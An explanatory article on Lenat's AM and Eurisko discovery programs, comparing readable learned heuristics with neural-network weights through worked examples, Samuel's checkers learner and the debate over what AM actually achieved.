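# Eurisko and learned heuristics: readable rules and neural-network weights in machine learning

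## What is the difference between a learned rule and a learned weight?

Eurisko was a computer program that learned by writing new rules of thumb. Douglas Lenat (1950–2023), an American computer scientist, conceived it in 1976 and developed it at Carnegie Mellon University and then at Stanford. The main paper on the program, Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), covers its work in eight subjects, including number theory, computer chip design and fleet design for a science-fiction war game. Lenat gave the program some concepts and rules to start with in each subject. The program ran experiments with them and stored what it learned as labelled records that a person could read. One rule from the number theory work is roughly that if a calculation needs an inverse function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. Nearly everything known about Eurisko's results comes from Lenat's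 own reports.

Most programs that learn today are neural networks, which store what they have learned in weights rather than in written rules. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one part of the network influences another, and training adjusts it. A large network has billions of weights, and nobody can read through them and find a sentence about inverse functions.

### Heuristics, expert systems and the bottleneck

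A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually helps but carries no guarantee. Lenat (1982), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, first defined it as knowledge that can suggest plausible actions or warn against implausible ones, but found this too loose because advice is of little use without some indication of when to follow it. So a heuristic needs a condition as well as an action. In one of his examples, for a program exploring mathematics, the condition is that an operation takes two things of the same kind, and the action is to try the operation with the same thing twice. Multiplication then yields squaring, addition yields doubling, and subtraction always yields zero, a small fact worth recording.

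Lenat argued that such rules work because the world is fairly continuous, so an action that helped in one situation will probably help in similar ones. The same reasoning explains why rules can fail where conditions change fast, as with stock prices, because a rule may be outdated before anyone gets much use out of it.

In the 1970s the most impressive users of heuristics were expert systems, programs that do a specialist's job by applying rules obtained from a human specialist. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes one called PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. All its medical knowledge was in 55 if-then rules, which were not in any medical textbook. Engineers had extracted them from one lung physiologist by working through 100 cases with him. A typical rule has four conditions, including two thresholds on lung volume measurements, and concludes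 with a confidence of 0.9 that the patient has emphysema. On 150 further cases, PUFF agreed with the human diagnosis about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match counted as agreement.

(PUFF's rules are full of numbers. Rules and weights do not differ in that one is verbal and the other numerical. They differ in whether each number has a label that tells a reader what it is for.)

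PUFF took less than 50 hours of the expert's time, but other projects had more difficulty because, as Feigenbaum put it, the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing." Lenat reported that experts asked directly for their rules of thumb usually deny having any or offer a small fraction of them. The interviewer then has to go through the field's objects and operations one by one, and then in pairs, asking each time what the expert does about them. Programs could use expertise much faster than people could type it in, a problem researchers called the knowledge bottleneck. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, added that many young and fast-growing fields had no experts to interview. The hope was that Eurisko would get around both difficulties by finding its own heuristics.

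### One invented example, worked both ways

Suppose a program has to learn which ships survive a battle in a game, given only their armour and agility, each rated from 0 to 1. The ships and numbers are invented, although Lenat's fleet designs did trade off armour against agility.

| Ship | Armour | Agility | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | survived |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | survived |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | survived |
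| D | 0.4 | 0.7 | lost |
| E | 0.3 | 0.3 | lost |
| F | 0.2 | 0.9 | survived |

A simple rule learner sorts the ships by armour, tries a cut between each pair of neighbours and counts the mistakes. A cut at 0.5, halfway between D and C, makes one mistake: it gives up F for lost. The best cut on agility makes two, so the program keeps the armour cut. It then repeats the search on the three ships below the cut and finds that agility of 0.8 separates F from D and E. The result has three lines:

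- If armour is at least 0.5, predict that the ship survives.
- Otherwise, if agility is at least 0.8, predict that it survives.
- Otherwise, predict that it is lost.

Now a tiny neural network for the same job. It has two intermediate nodes, and each one takes a weighted sum of armour and agility and replaces any negative result with zero. The network adds the two nodes together into a score, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a prediction of survival. That makes six weights, two going into each node and one coming out. Suppose that part-way through training five of them have settled, and only the armour weight into the first node, *w*, is still moving:

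- first node = max(0, *w* × armour + 0 × agility)
- second node = max(0, −2 × armour + 1 × agility)
- score = 1 × first node + 1 × second node

Suppose *w* is 0.5 and the input is ship B. The first node's value is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The second node's sum is −1.6 + 0.5 = −1.1, which counts as zero because it is negative. The score is therefore 0.4, and the network wrongly predicts a loss. The target for a surviving ship is 1, so the error is 0.6. The standard correction to a weight is the product of a step size (here 0.5), the error, the node's outgoing weight, and the input that the weight acted on. For *w* that gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.24, so *w* rises from 0.5 to 0.74. This change alone raises the score for B to 0.59, which makes the prediction correct.

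Real training repeatedly adjusts all the weights in this way, using backpropagation to work out each weight's share of the error. Suppose training stops here, with *w* at 1. The scores for ships A to F are then 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7, and the network gets all six right, as the three rules do.

No single weight means "armour matters", not even *w*, the obvious candidate. The effect of armour on the score is +1 for some ships and −1 for others, and neither figure can be attributed to one weight. For ship B, an extra 0.1 of armour adds 0.1 to the score. For ship F, both nodes are active, so the same increase adds 0.1 through the first node and removes 0.2 through the second, and the score goes down. If F's armour is raised to 0.45 and its agility is unchanged, its score falls to 0.45 and the network now predicts a loss. The size of a weight also means little alone, because doubling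 *w* and halving the weight on the way out of the first node would leave every prediction unchanged.

This is a small example of a distributed representation, which stores each concept across many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. Here the importance of armour is stored partly in *w*, partly in the −2 and partly in the output weights, and the −2 also helps define the exception for very agile ships. A patient reader can work out by hand how six weights combine, but nobody can do so for billions.

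The list of three rules is an interpretable model, meaning a learned model that a person can read and follow without a separate explanation. A reader can quickly see why it gives a particular answer and decide whether to believe it. The rules can still be wrong. For the modified F, with armour 0.45 and agility 0.9, they predict survival while the network predicts a loss, and six battles cannot show which prediction is correct.

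### Reading a rule, predicting the system, correcting it

A person can read one rule without being able to predict what the whole system will do or to correct it. Discussions of readable knowledge tend to treat these three abilities as one.

PUFF shows that a person can read every rule in a system and still fail to predict its conclusions. The physiologist who supplied the rules could read them all, but Feigenbaum reported that he was sometimes surprised by gaps and inconsistencies in them, and by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from them. Each rule looked sensible by itself, and the trouble came from the combination. The engineers found these errors by running more cases, much as they would test a program that nobody could read. Being able to read the rules then helped them find the one at fault.

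Correcting a readable rule is harder still, because the editor may need to know the reason behind it to change it safely. Lenat's second 1983 paper gives the example of an expert system for chemical spills, with three rules that prescribe lime for sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. The lime runs out, and lye looks like the nearest substitute. Anyone can replace "lime" with "lye" in the rules, but the edited rules work only for acetic and hydrochloric acid. Lime neutralises all three acids, but with sulphuric acid it also forms an insoluble compound that settles out, while the compound that lye forms stays dissolved. The original rules didn't include this reason. Lenat's remedy was to have the expert record a justification with each rule, though he conceded that justifications are the hardest part to get, because experts rarely state them.

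Still, with a rule, the editor at least knows where to start. Suppose a designer wants to raise the bar for armour in the invented ships example from 0.5 to 0.65. In the rule list, that means changing one number, and it affects only ships with armour between the two values. The network contains no such bar. Lowering *w* to about 0.77 has the desired effect on ships like C, since 0.77 × 0.65 is about 0.5. But it also lowers the score of a ship with armour 0.2 and agility 0.72 from 0.52 to 0.47, which changes the prediction for that ship even though the designer didn't mean to affect lightly armoured ships. For this reason, people seldom correct networks by hand. They usually supply more examples and train again, then test to find out what else has changed.

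### Samuel's checkers program

Learning by adjusting numbers is at least as old as learning by writing rules. By 1955, two decades before Eurisko, Arthur Samuel of IBM had a checkers program that learned this way, and he showed it on American television in February 1956. Samuel reported in his 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, that such a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it after eight or ten hours of machine time.

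Samuel's checkers program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. The score was a sum of measurements of the board, such as how many squares a side could move to, each multiplied by a coefficient. These coefficients are weights under another name. Samuel fixed the coefficient for being ahead in pieces, because it defined the goal of the game, and the program learned the others. He wrote 38 further measurements. The program used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve.

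The program learned by playing against a copy of itself. At each turn it calculated a score by looking ahead from the new position, then compared it with the score it had given the board one move earlier. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, and the measurements that had counted in the program's favour deserved more weight. For each measurement, the program kept a running correlation between the measurement's sign and the direction of these errors. It set the sizes of the weights from these correlations, in powers of two, and reversed a weight's sign if the correlation was negative. After each move, the measurement with the weakest correlation received a mark against it. In the first trials, a measurement with eight marks went to the back of the reserve list.

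Samuel printed a table of what the program had learned after 42 games of a second, steadier series. In it, control of the centre by kings had a coefficient of 2 to the power 16 and a correlation of 0.40. A checkers player can understand that entry because Samuel had defined the measurement himself, as one point for each king on any of eight central squares. Learned weights are readable when each one multiplies something a person has already named, but not when training also has to create the intermediate quantities, as it did with the two nodes in the ship example.

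Even these labelled weights were a poor guide to what the program would do next, at least early on. Over the 28 games of the first series, at least 20 different measurements had the largest coefficient at some point. Two of them later regained that position with the opposite sign, so people reading the table a few games apart could have drawn opposite conclusions.

The labels also had a drawback. Samuel wanted the program to invent its own measurements, but he knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so. He had to supply them by hand, and he could not define some of the concepts that checkers experts seemed to use. His program learned, but it still faced the knowledge bottleneck. He knew of an alternative, which he called the "Neural-Net Approach", of training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment. He expected this approach to lead eventually to general-purpose learning machines,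 whereas his own method needed new programming for every task. He did not pursue it because the networks that anyone could build or simulate in 1959 were far too small compared with the nervous systems of animals.

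## What did Eurisko's predecessor AM discover, and why did it stall?

Lenat built Eurisko because his earlier program, AM, had run out of useful things to find. AM, the subject of his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford, was a discovery system, a program that looks for new concepts and conjectures without a set target. It started with elementary set theory, and in about an hour of computer time it reached prime numbers and some well-known statements about them. After that, most of what it produced was worthless.

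### How AM chose what to do

Lenat gave AM 115 starting concepts, such as set, union and equality, according to *Overview* (1976), a draft chapter of the thesis. Each concept was a record with slots for information such as its definition, examples and generalisations, and most slots were empty. AM had no numbers and no notion of proof. Lenat also wrote heuristics, 243 by his later count, and attached each to the concept it was about. One was that if things fail a test ten times as often as they pass it, a looser version may be more interesting.

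AM only filled in slots. It kept an agenda of tasks, such as "find examples of sets", ranked by the strength of the reasons for doing them. On each cycle it took the top task, gathered the heuristics attached to the task's concept and to the more general concepts above it, and ran them, usually for less than 30 seconds. A heuristic could fill a slot, create a new concept or add tasks to the agenda. Each concept also had a Worth from 0 to 1000, which fell gradually over time and rose when AM found something interesting about the concept. Tasks about concepts with high Worth tended to rank higher. A typical run had about 200 tasks.

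### From sets to Goldbach's conjecture

Another thesis chapter, *Results* (1976), lists the tasks in what was perhaps AM's best run. AM began by generating examples of sets and similar structures, including bags, which can hold the same item more than once.

When AM looked for pairs of equal structures, it found very few, since two structures picked at random rarely match. It then applied its heuristic for loosening tests that mostly fail. A test for whether two lists are equal can compare their first items, then their second items, and so on until both lists run out. If the test skips comparing the items, it only checks whether the lists run out together. AM produced this looser test, Same-size, along with some useless ones.

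AM next applied an operation called Canonize to Equal and Same-size. Canonize takes a strict test and a looser one, and looks for a way to rewrite objects so that two of them pass the looser test exactly when their rewritten forms pass the strict one. In this case, AM replaced every item in a bag with the same symbol, T, so the bags (a, b, b) and (c, d, e) both became (T, T, T). AM made a concept of the bags that contain only Ts, and Lenat renamed it "Numbers".

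AM arrived at arithmetic by restricting its bag operations to these new bags. Combining (T, T) and (T, T, T) gives five Ts, which is addition, and removing one T is subtracting one. To multiply, AM replaced each T in the first bag with a copy of the second bag and joined the copies, so two and three gave six. It also found multiplication in other ways, including repeated addition, and raised multiplication's Worth when the results agreed.

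Another of AM's heuristics is to look at the inverse of any interesting operation. The inverse of multiplication takes a number and lists every bag of numbers greater than 1 with that product. For 12, the bags are (12), (2, 6), (3, 4) and (2, 2, 3). From these lists AM formed the concept of divisors, and then it grouped numbers by how many divisors they have. No number has zero divisors, and only 1 has one. The numbers with exactly two are the primes (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on). Those with three, such as 4, 9 and 25, all turned out to be squares of primes, so AM raised the Worth of both groups.

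AM then returned to the bags of factors and kept only those containing nothing but primes. Every number it tested had exactly one such bag, which for 12 is (2, 2, 3). This is the unique factorisation theorem, though AM had no proof. AM had already set up an analogy between multiplication and addition, so it tried the same thing with sums. Every even number it tested was a sum of primes, and Lenat named this pattern Goldbach's conjecture.

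Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of *two* primes, but AM may have found a weaker claim. The list of tasks defines the inverse of addition over bags of any size, and on that definition the claim is trivial, because every even number is a sum of twos. *Overview* gives the conjecture with two primes, and a footnote to the list of tasks also assumes pairs, so AM may have found the actual conjecture, though the list alone doesn't show which version it found.

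AM also accepted at least one false conjecture in this run, that a product is a perfect square only if every number multiplied is a square. It had found only a few examples, and evidently no counterexamples such as 2 × 8 = 16.

Very little of this was new to mathematicians. The best candidate for a new idea was AM's study of numbers with unusually many divisors, which Lenat had thought a waste of time while AM was pursuing it. In *Evaluating AM* (1976), a chapter of his thesis, he explains that he developed the idea by hand and then learned that the mathematician Ramanujan had proposed the same definition in 1915.

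### How much did Lenat put in?

In the early 1980s, Lenat told Stephen Wolfram, who later created the software Mathematica, that AM had discovered nontrivial theorems. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) recalls being dismissive and asking, "What did you put in? What did you get out?"

Lenat's accounts of AM's output vary. According to the summary of his conference paper, *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in one hour. But according to *Results*, a run ended with about 300 concepts, 115 of which had been there at the start. Of the 185 or so new ones, Lenat counted 25 as winners, 100 as acceptable and 60 as losers.

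*Evaluating AM* describes all the discoveries as coming from totally unguided runs, but the list of tasks shows that Lenat intervened. He renamed several concepts along the way, and when AM's own methods for finding square roots, factors and divisors proved slow, he supplied better ones. This didn't tell AM what to explore next, but the faster methods did help, because AM found its patterns by looking through the examples they produced.

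AM's starting concepts also helped it discover arithmetic. Lenat conceded in his 1983 paper on Eurisko that this discovery means little, because AM started with bags, which are the natural way to represent what arithmetic works on.

The most impressive step in AM's run was from bags to numbers. Ken Haase, then at MIT, had rebuilt parts of AM and Eurisko, and he examined this step closely in *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987). He found that AM used Canonize only once, for this step. It produced a set of tokens, which were bags of identical Ts. A bag of five Ts stands for "five" only if someone takes it to represent every collection of five things. Haase thought Lenat supplied that connection when he named the concept "Numbers".

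Haase argued that it mattered in practice, not just philosophically, who thought of the tokens as numbers. Even if the program went on to do arithmetic correctly, Canonize could not work on its own results. It recognised only a handful of groupings, which came from simple changes to lists such as adding, deleting or reordering items. A bag of Ts has no further structure for such changes to reveal. Haase argued that a better version would produce the actual classes (for example, the class of all lists with five elements) and could then group those classes in turn. Grouping whole numbers by their remainders gives modular arithmetic, and grouping pairs of numbers can give fractions. Haase was building a program called Cyrano based on this approach.

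His analysis fits the gaps in AM's mathematics. *Overview* reports that AM never mastered remainders and was never close to discovering fractions.

### The hit rate falls

AM's hit rate, the share of its new concepts that turned out to be useful, started at 62.5 percent and fell to less than 10 percent after some 200 discoveries, according to the journalist George Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984). Lenat told Johnson in an interview that AM started "doing silly things, one after another", such as defining numbers that are both odd and even.

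These percentages are less reliable than they look. The first is exactly 125 in 200, and the thesis's 25 winners and 100 acceptable concepts also total 125, so the figure probably comes from Lenat's own estimates. *Evaluating AM* counts only about half of the new concepts as acceptable. Lenat judged the concepts himself in each case. Still, nobody seems to dispute the decline, and the thesis gives plenty of examples of bad concepts. One operation checked whether two sets were equal and then inserted the answer, true or false, into a third set. AM also repeatedly composed Compose, an operation that joins two operations into one, with itself.

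Lenat first attributed the stall to a shortage of suitable heuristics. He had written them for sets and similar structures, and AM could not write new ones for the concepts it created. By the time it was working on numbers, it often had to fall back on rules about objects in general. According to Johnson, Lenat tested this by adding some heuristics for the new material, and the hit rate rose slightly. The rise gives some support to his explanation, but its small size suggests that something else was also wrong.

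### Short programs in Lisp

By 1983 Lenat had a different explanation. AM was written in Lisp, a programming language with roots in mathematical logic, and the definition of each concept was a small Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. AM made new concepts with mutation operators, which are procedures that change or combine existing concepts. Lenat wrote that AM was in effect exploring the space of small Lisp programs and identifying afterwards what mathematics they expressed.

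His example is SetOfSets, the concept of a set whose members are all sets. In slightly simplified Lisp, its definition is:

`(AND (Set s) (EVERY s Set))`

The first part checks that *s* is a set, and the second checks that every member of *s* is a set. To generalise the concept, AM could replace "Set" with "List":

`(AND (List s) (EVERY s List))`

AM would treat the new program as the definition of a concept similar to SetOfSets but more general. It would create a record for the concept and perhaps look for examples and conjectures later. This works here because a list of lists is a sensible concept. AM found it by swapping one word for another, without needing to understand lists, and the result was meaningful because Lisp is close enough to mathematics.

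This worked well while definitions were a couple of lines long, but AM built new concepts out of old ones, and the definitions grew to half a page. For example, if each position in a program can hold one of ten symbols, there are 10,000 possible programs of four symbols and 10 to the power 40 of forty symbols. More of the long programs may be useful in total, but they are probably much more thinly spread, so a blind change will rarely produce one. The parts of a long program also depend on one another. Changing only one "Set" to "List" in SetOfSets safely gives a list of sets or a set of lists, but in half a page of code, a change in one place usually conflicts with something elsewhere.

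Lenat wrote that, seen this way, it seems "much more like a fluke that AM worked". He listed four possible remedies: new mutation operators, new heuristics to guide them, a different set of slots that would make definitions short again, and a human partner. He thought the last two were the most promising, and he developed a new language for Eurisko's heuristics based on the idea of shorter definitions.

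### The dispute over what AM really did

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as a case study of a wider problem. They argued that much AI research built impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which left other researchers with little to build on. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure" and listed places where the thesis left it unclear how the code actually worked.

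Lenat drafted a reply in October 1982, before his critics' paper appeared. He strongly agreed with their moral and only wished that they had picked someone else's program. Looking at the seven-year-old code again sent shivers down his spine. He admitted some sloppiness in the thesis, but the critics had guessed the right answer in most of the unclear cases, which he took as a sign that it wasn't *too* sloppy. He insisted that AM's control structure was as he had described it, but conceded that he had not described the rules in enough detail.

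Lenat conceded that although his thesis listed the heuristics one by one, he had often merged several into a single large rule in the code. Counted that way, AM had about 150 rules, some of them very big. *Evaluating AM* adds that there was no easy way to have AM print its heuristics in a form that an untrained person could follow. People who read the 243 rules in the thesis were therefore reading Lenat's description of the program, and they could not safely predict from it what the code would do.

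Lenat also agreed that the passages the critics found obscure were central to how AM worked. They concerned the writing and testing of tiny Lisp programs, which he now called a fundamental source of AM's power. He regretted having called some of this material a "hack" in the thesis.

Lenat and Brown replied to the critique in the same issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, they emphasized how a program represents its concepts and asked "where the meaning really resides" in what such programs discover.

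Haase studied AM closely, but his account of how it reached Goldbach's conjecture differs from the one in the thesis. He wrote that AM added primes together and noticed that the sums were exactly the even numbers, which can't be quite right, since 2 + 3 is 5.

Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, thought the real failure was that nobody had followed up AM's interesting behaviour with the studies needed to find out what caused its successes and failures. In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI mailing list, Dietterich (1987) counted three successive explanations from Lenat: the heuristics, the fit between Lisp and mathematics, and most recently the lack of common-sense knowledge. None had been rigorously tested. Lenat had already called his own argument circular in 1983, because he had drawn his principles from the same results he used them to explain.

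Dietterich guessed that AM's ways of making concepts produced so much interesting mathematics that a program trying every combination would do nearly as well. If so, the heuristics, the Lisp definitions and any extra knowledge of the world would be unimportant. His evidence was a program by Weimin Shen at Carnegie Mellon, which applied a set of operators by brute force. It found addition, multiplication, squaring, square roots and more without changing the inside of any definition. Dietterich's list of its discoveries includes neither primes nor any conjecture about them, so it covers only AM's earlier discoveries.

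The thesis contains some evidence for each side. On the route from sets to Goldbach's conjecture, AM clearly altered the inside of a definition only once, when it loosened equality. In the other steps it mostly restricted, combined or inverted whole concepts, which counts against the Lisp explanation.

Lenat also ran experiments on AM, described in *Results*. When he gave every starting concept the same Worth, AM made largely the same major discoveries in the same order but took about three times as long. Having AM choose at random from the top 20 or so tasks also slowed it by a factor of about three. When he made the starting Worths equal, kept every task on the agenda, and had AM pick from the whole list at random, it progressed at least a hundred times more slowly. Good ranking therefore saved a great deal of time, which counts against the view that heuristics hardly matter.

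But heuristics still proposed every task in these experiments, even the random ones, so none of them shows what AM could have found without its rules. Removing different groups of heuristics and rerunning the program would have been a better test. *Evaluating AM* recommends doing very little of this, because each run took an hour or two of computer time and the likely benefit was small.

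## How did Eurisko store its heuristics and learn new ones?

AM could run its heuristics but could not examine or change them, because Lenat had written them as single blocks of Lisp code. Eurisko kept each heuristic in the same kind of record as a set, a number or a weapon, so a heuristic for improving concepts could also work on other heuristics, and even on itself. Lenat called this the most important decision in the program's design. It took years to produce good results, and much of that time went into working out the format of the records.

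### Units and slots

Lenat called the records units. Like AM's records they had named slots, and each usually took up about half a page. To prepare the program for the fleet game, Lenat added 146 units by hand. One of them, EnergyGun, describes a weapon that ships can carry. He made it in June 1981 by editing the unit for a nuclear missile. These are some of its slots:

| Slot | Entry | Meaning |
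|---|---|---|
| IsA | DefensiveWeaponType, OffensiveWeaponType, PhysGameObj | The classes that energy guns belong to |
| AttackInfo | EnergyGunAttackInfo | Another unit, which gives the gun's chances of hitting |
| Rarity | 0.11, 1, 9 | Of nine weapons examined in a recent run, one was an energy gun |
| Worth | 100 | How useful energy guns are on ships |
| MyWorth | 400 | How useful this record has been to Eurisko |
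| MyCreator | DLenat | Who typed the unit in |

The energy gun's Worth and MyWorth both started at 500 and fell for unrelated reasons. Dozens of simulated battles showed that a ship could buy enough armour to be immune to energy guns. After that, almost every ship had that armour, so ships with energy guns kept losing and the weapon's Worth dropped to 100. MyWorth fell to 400 because Eurisko had spent some time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons, with little result.

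The prefix "My" marks information about the record itself. A slot called Creator, without the prefix, would name the inventor of the energy gun. Lenat insisted on such distinctions because ordinary statements are ambiguous. He listed six readings of "The size of ships is large", including that each ship is large, that there are many ships, and that the units about ships take up a lot of memory.

Units also avoid repetition through inheritance. EnergyGun points to more general units, such as WeaponType, and the program looks there for facts that EnergyGun lacks. If a new regulation changes how ships may group their weapons, someone edits WeaponType once and every weapon inherits the change.

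Each kind of slot also has its own unit. The unit for IsA records that any concept may have an IsA slot, that the slot's entries must be classes, and that its inverse is the Examples slot. So when the program adds DefensiveWeaponType to the IsA slot of EnergyGun, it also adds EnergyGun to the Examples slot of DefensiveWeaponType. Eurisko had almost a thousand kinds of slot by the time of Lenat's 1982 paper. Many were empty until the program needed them. It then worked out the entries from other slots and saved the results.

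All this depended on RLL, short for Representation Language Language, which Lenat built with Russell Greiner and others. A representation language is a set of conventions for storing facts, and most languages fix these conventions in advance. Greiner (1981), in *Overview of EURISKO*, argued that no fixed set would suit every subject the program was meant to explore. In RLL the conventions were units that could be edited like any others. Greiner gives the example of the unit that picks the next task from an agenda, where reversing one comparison sign would make the program take the least promising task instead of the most promising.

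Such openness could have made the program very slow, so RLL kept a fast, compiled version of each procedure beside the readable one and recompiled it after any edit. Greiner's draft is unfinished, and much of it describes plans. It includes an imaginary conversation in which Eurisko learns chip design from a user, but Greiner acknowledges that people were still making almost all the significant changes to the system.

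### A heuristic as a unit

One of AM's useful steps was to loosen a test that almost always failed. Lenat printed the unit for this heuristic, with contents that include the following:

- **Quick check:** the program has just finished a task about some test, P.
- **Full check:** P comes out true less than 5 percent as often as the average test.
- **Resources:** at least 10 seconds of computer time and 300 cells of memory are available.
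- **New task:** find more general versions of P.
- **Conjectures:** P is less interesting than expected, more general versions may be better, and more specialised ones may be very bad.
- **Changes to Worth:** lower P by 10 percent and its specialisations by 50 percent, and raise its generalisations by 20 percent.

Suppose P has a Worth of 500, and one specialisation and one generalisation of P each have 400. The heuristic lowers P's Worth to 450 and the specialisation's to 200, and raises the generalisation's to 480. Tasks about the generalisation are now more likely to reach the top of the agenda.

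Other slots record the heuristic's average running time (9.4 seconds), its Worth (600), a good result (loosening equality into a test for equal length) and a bad one (a test that compares only the first items of two lists). Other heuristics can use these entries to evaluate this one.

### Topics, tasks and rules

Eurisko ran three nested loops. The outer loop chose a topic, such as games or number theory. The middle loop chose a task within that topic, and the inner loop chose heuristics to apply to the task. Each loop selected something, carried it out, and then reviewed what happened.

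AM had one agenda. Eurisko began with eight topics, each with its own agenda, and stayed with a topic for minutes to hours of computer time, or in rare cases days. Lenat reasoned that research in any field has dull stretches between bursts of discovery, so a program that left a field whenever progress slowed would make only superficial discoveries in many fields.

To file a new task, the program followed links from the task's concept to more general ones until it reached a topic. A task about palindromic numbers, for instance, went on the agendas for both number theory and aesthetics, because palindromic numbers are also symmetrical constructions. Heuristics could also reorganise the agendas; one was to split any agenda with more than four times the average number of tasks. In one run, Eurisko separated the fleet game's agenda from that of other games, then merged the two again days later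 when it ran short of things to try.

Before starting a task, Eurisko checked whether the reasons for it still held. Reasons often stopped holding while a task waited, but new ones seldom appeared, so a task's rating almost never rose. The program could therefore re-rate only the task at the top of the list. If that task's rating fell below the next one's, the program put it back in the list and checked the new top task.

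Eurisko then collected the relevant heuristics, as AM had done, and assembled a rule interpreter, a procedure that decided which parts of which heuristics to run and in what order. If time was short, the interpreter checked early whether there was enough time to run each heuristic, but for a vital task it might skip that check. If there were very few candidates, it did not sort them. If the user seemed impatient, it ran the parts that print messages first. Other things being equal, it preferred specific heuristics to general ones, and those with high Worth to those with low Worth.

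After each task, Eurisko reviewed how many heuristics had succeeded and how much time and memory the task had used. If the task had failed, Eurisko usually put it back on the agenda, together with new tasks that might remove the obstacle. If one of those new tasks succeeded, Eurisko raised the priority of the original task when it reviewed the new one.

The fleet game started this way. The unit for playing a fleet battle had no examples, so a general heuristic put "find examples" on the games agenda. Lenat chose games as the topic by pointing at it on the screen. After a few tasks with higher ratings, including working out how games in general differ from two-player games, Eurisko reached the task of finding an example battle. To do this, it had to design fleets and simulate a fight between them.

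The control loops were units too, so heuristics could inspect them, which helped with monitoring. A heuristic's quick check is supposed to be much faster than its full check, but the timing records often exposed new heuristics whose quick check was slower. Lenat had originally made the loops units so that Eurisko could improve its own control code, but he reported that its attempts always produced bugs.

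### Why changing heuristics first failed

In 1976 Lenat planned to treat heuristics as one more subject for a program like AM. He expected the small changes that had worked on mathematical definitions to work on heuristics too, but he wrote that "time after time, the results were terrible."

At that stage, each heuristic was only nominally a unit. It had an IF slot and a THEN slot, each containing a large block of Lisp, and many of these blocks were over a page long. Lisp happened to suit short mathematical definitions, but not heuristics. Lenat noted that most small changes to a program have either no effect or a drastic, usually catastrophic one.

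Lenat and his colleagues broke up the blocks of IF and THEN code by looking for actions that many heuristics had in common. Many heuristics printed a message just before finishing, for example, so the team created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint, moved the messages there and left out the shared details. They repeated this for other categories of tests and actions until no heuristic had a plain IF or THEN slot. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3.

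If the heuristic for loosening rare tests were written as one long block, a blind change might delete a line that defines P but leave other lines that refer to it, and the program would crash. With separate slots, Eurisko can replace one entry with another of the same kind, such as changing the new task from "find more general versions of P" to "find more examples of P". The new heuristic may give bad advice, but Eurisko can still run it and check the results.

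The entries in each slot also follow a predictable pattern. For example, entries in the slot for defining new concepts always have the same format. They create units, usually by copying an existing one with some changes, and take about ten seconds for each. When the program changes an entry, it can limit itself to changes that fit this pattern.

Lenat reported that a high percentage of the altered heuristics were good once heuristics were split into small pieces, but he gave no before-and-after figures. People had also done much of the splitting, and had built some of their own understanding of heuristics into the slots. This let the program produce sensible variations without having that understanding itself.

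### New slots for new subjects

When Eurisko moves into a new subject, its old slots are no longer suited to organizing the new material, and the entries in its units grow long again. AM had the same problem, with definitions half a page long. Lenat concluded that Eurisko had to learn new kinds of slot as well as new heuristics.

Lenat's main example comes from chip design. Every device had a slot called Parts, which held only a few entries while the devices were simple. Then Eurisko began to study devices with dozens or sometimes hundreds of parts. One of its heuristics applied to any kind of slot with three times the average number of entries. It recommended looking for more specialised slots to replace the large one, which put a task on an agenda.

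When Eurisko reached the task, another heuristic gave it ways to divide the entries, such as by how it used them, how it had defined them or what format they had. Dividing them by format worked, because gates, wires, doped regions (areas of treated silicon) and channel regions each had a recognisable format. After that, devices had slots called Gates, DopedRegions and so on, and no explicit Parts slot. Eurisko could then turn heuristics about parts in general into heuristics about gates or wires.

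Eurisko rarely invented slots, on average about one for every seven heuristics it found, but Lenat considered inventing them one of its most important long-term activities. He compared a set of slots to a vocabulary, because the right word can make a thought short enough to state easily.

In the best case, Eurisko could store a whole heuristic as one word. Every concept had a DefinedUsing slot, which listed the concepts in its definition, and a GoodConjecUnits slot, which listed the concepts that shared interesting conjectures with it. AM had defined primes using divisors, and primes and divisors shared good conjectures. Eurisko found the same overlap for several other concepts and recorded the pattern by adding the word "GoodConjecUnits" to the unit for DefinedUsing.

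One rule is that whenever the program defines a concept in terms of another, it should expect interesting conjectures relating the two. Lenat argued that this rule and a related one would have given AM the common sense to prefer unique factorisation to Goldbach's conjecture, because primes come from multiplication and division, while Goldbach's conjecture is about addition.

### Where new heuristics came from

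Lenat described discovery as a cycle of gathering examples, looking for patterns, testing them, and defining new concepts that make the best conjectures shorter to state. AM followed these steps, and Eurisko added two rarer ones, turning experience into new heuristics and changing the representation. Heuristics guided every step, including the creation of new heuristics.

Some heuristics generated others directly. One looked for two slots in a unit that could hold the same type of thing, and created a heuristic recommending the case where their entries are equal. Applied to the unit for functions, where two arguments can be of the same type, it produced the advice to try the same argument twice, which turns multiplication into squaring. When it paired an argument with the result, it produced the advice to look for inputs that a function leaves unchanged. Both are good heuristics, and they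 show that the method could reach useful advice, but they don't show that it found anything new, because Lenat had already written versions of them for AM.

Other heuristics came from data. After each simulated battle, Eurisko listed the differences between the fleets and proposed several general rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. Suppose the winning fleet had more ships and thicker armour. That battle alone can't show whether the lesson is "build more ships" or "add armour". Eurisko first checked the candidate rules against its records of earlier battles. If more than one rule remained, it designed fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and tested them in simulated battles.

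Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Eurisko then kept all the rules involved, slightly lowered their Worth, and tried a very different design. Lenat attributed the apparent power of this way of learning from examples to slots that suited ship design, and did not claim that the method was new.

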